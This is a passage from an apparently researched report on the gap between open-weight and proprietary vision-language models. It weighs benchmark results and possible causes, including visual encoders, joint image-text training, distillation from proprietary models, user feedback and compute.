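*Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* also identified visual encoding as the main thing to improve. It tested 19 models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on matching assembly diagrams to video of people building IKEA furniture. The finding helps to explain why such models fail, but it cannot show that proprietary models have better encoders, because the developers of proprietary models do not publish their encoders.

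Open-weight models may also be catching up because developers now train on pictures and text together instead of adding vision to a finished language model. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes training on about 15 trillion mixed tokens and compares several ways of combining the two kinds of data. The comparison tests which method works best for Moonshot, but it does not measure how much that method narrowed the gap with proprietary models.

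Open-weight developers may also train their models on the answers of proprietary ones, a practice called distillation. This would fit a lag of a few months, since a proprietary model has to exist before others can train on its answers. In April 2026, Epoch AI discussed distillation and the movement of skilled staff as ways for open-weight companies to compete.

MME-RealWorld contains an indirect test of distillation. ShareGPT4V has a design much like LLaVA-1.5's, but its training data adds picture descriptions written by GPT-4V. On perception, the 7-billion-parameter versions of the two models scored 26.7% and 26.5%, and the 13-billion-parameter versions both scored 28.4%. Learning from GPT-4V made no visible difference, but both models shrink pictures heavily, which may have hidden any benefit on such detailed images. The result is also from 2024, so it is weak evidence of what developers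 can do with larger amounts of such data today.

Explanations for why the gap persists are mostly conjecture. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that proprietary developers may train directly on user feedback, and argues that revenue pays for further investment. Both could matter for vision, because a popular service receives many photographs and screenshots, along with signs of whether its answers helped. But developers do not disclose how much they gain from this. Private image collections and larger training budgets are also plausible causes, and equally hard to check. Measuring the effect of computing power alone would require training otherwise identical models on different compute budgets and comparing their visual scores. The 2024 results give some reason to doubt that scale decides everything, since a model with 7 billion parameters led every proprietary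 one on perception.

Interconnects also argues that the best proprietary models keep making new tasks possible, which leaves open-weight models in "perpetual catch-up." Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly concludes that the gap "resets every release cycle." The visual results fit this description, with small gaps on MMMU and RealWorldQA and a gap of about 27 points on Humanity's Sixth Sense. But test makers look for questions that current models fail, so new tests have more room for a large gap than old ones. Rerunning Humanity's Sixth Sense on the open-weight models of 2027 would show how much of its gap was temporary.
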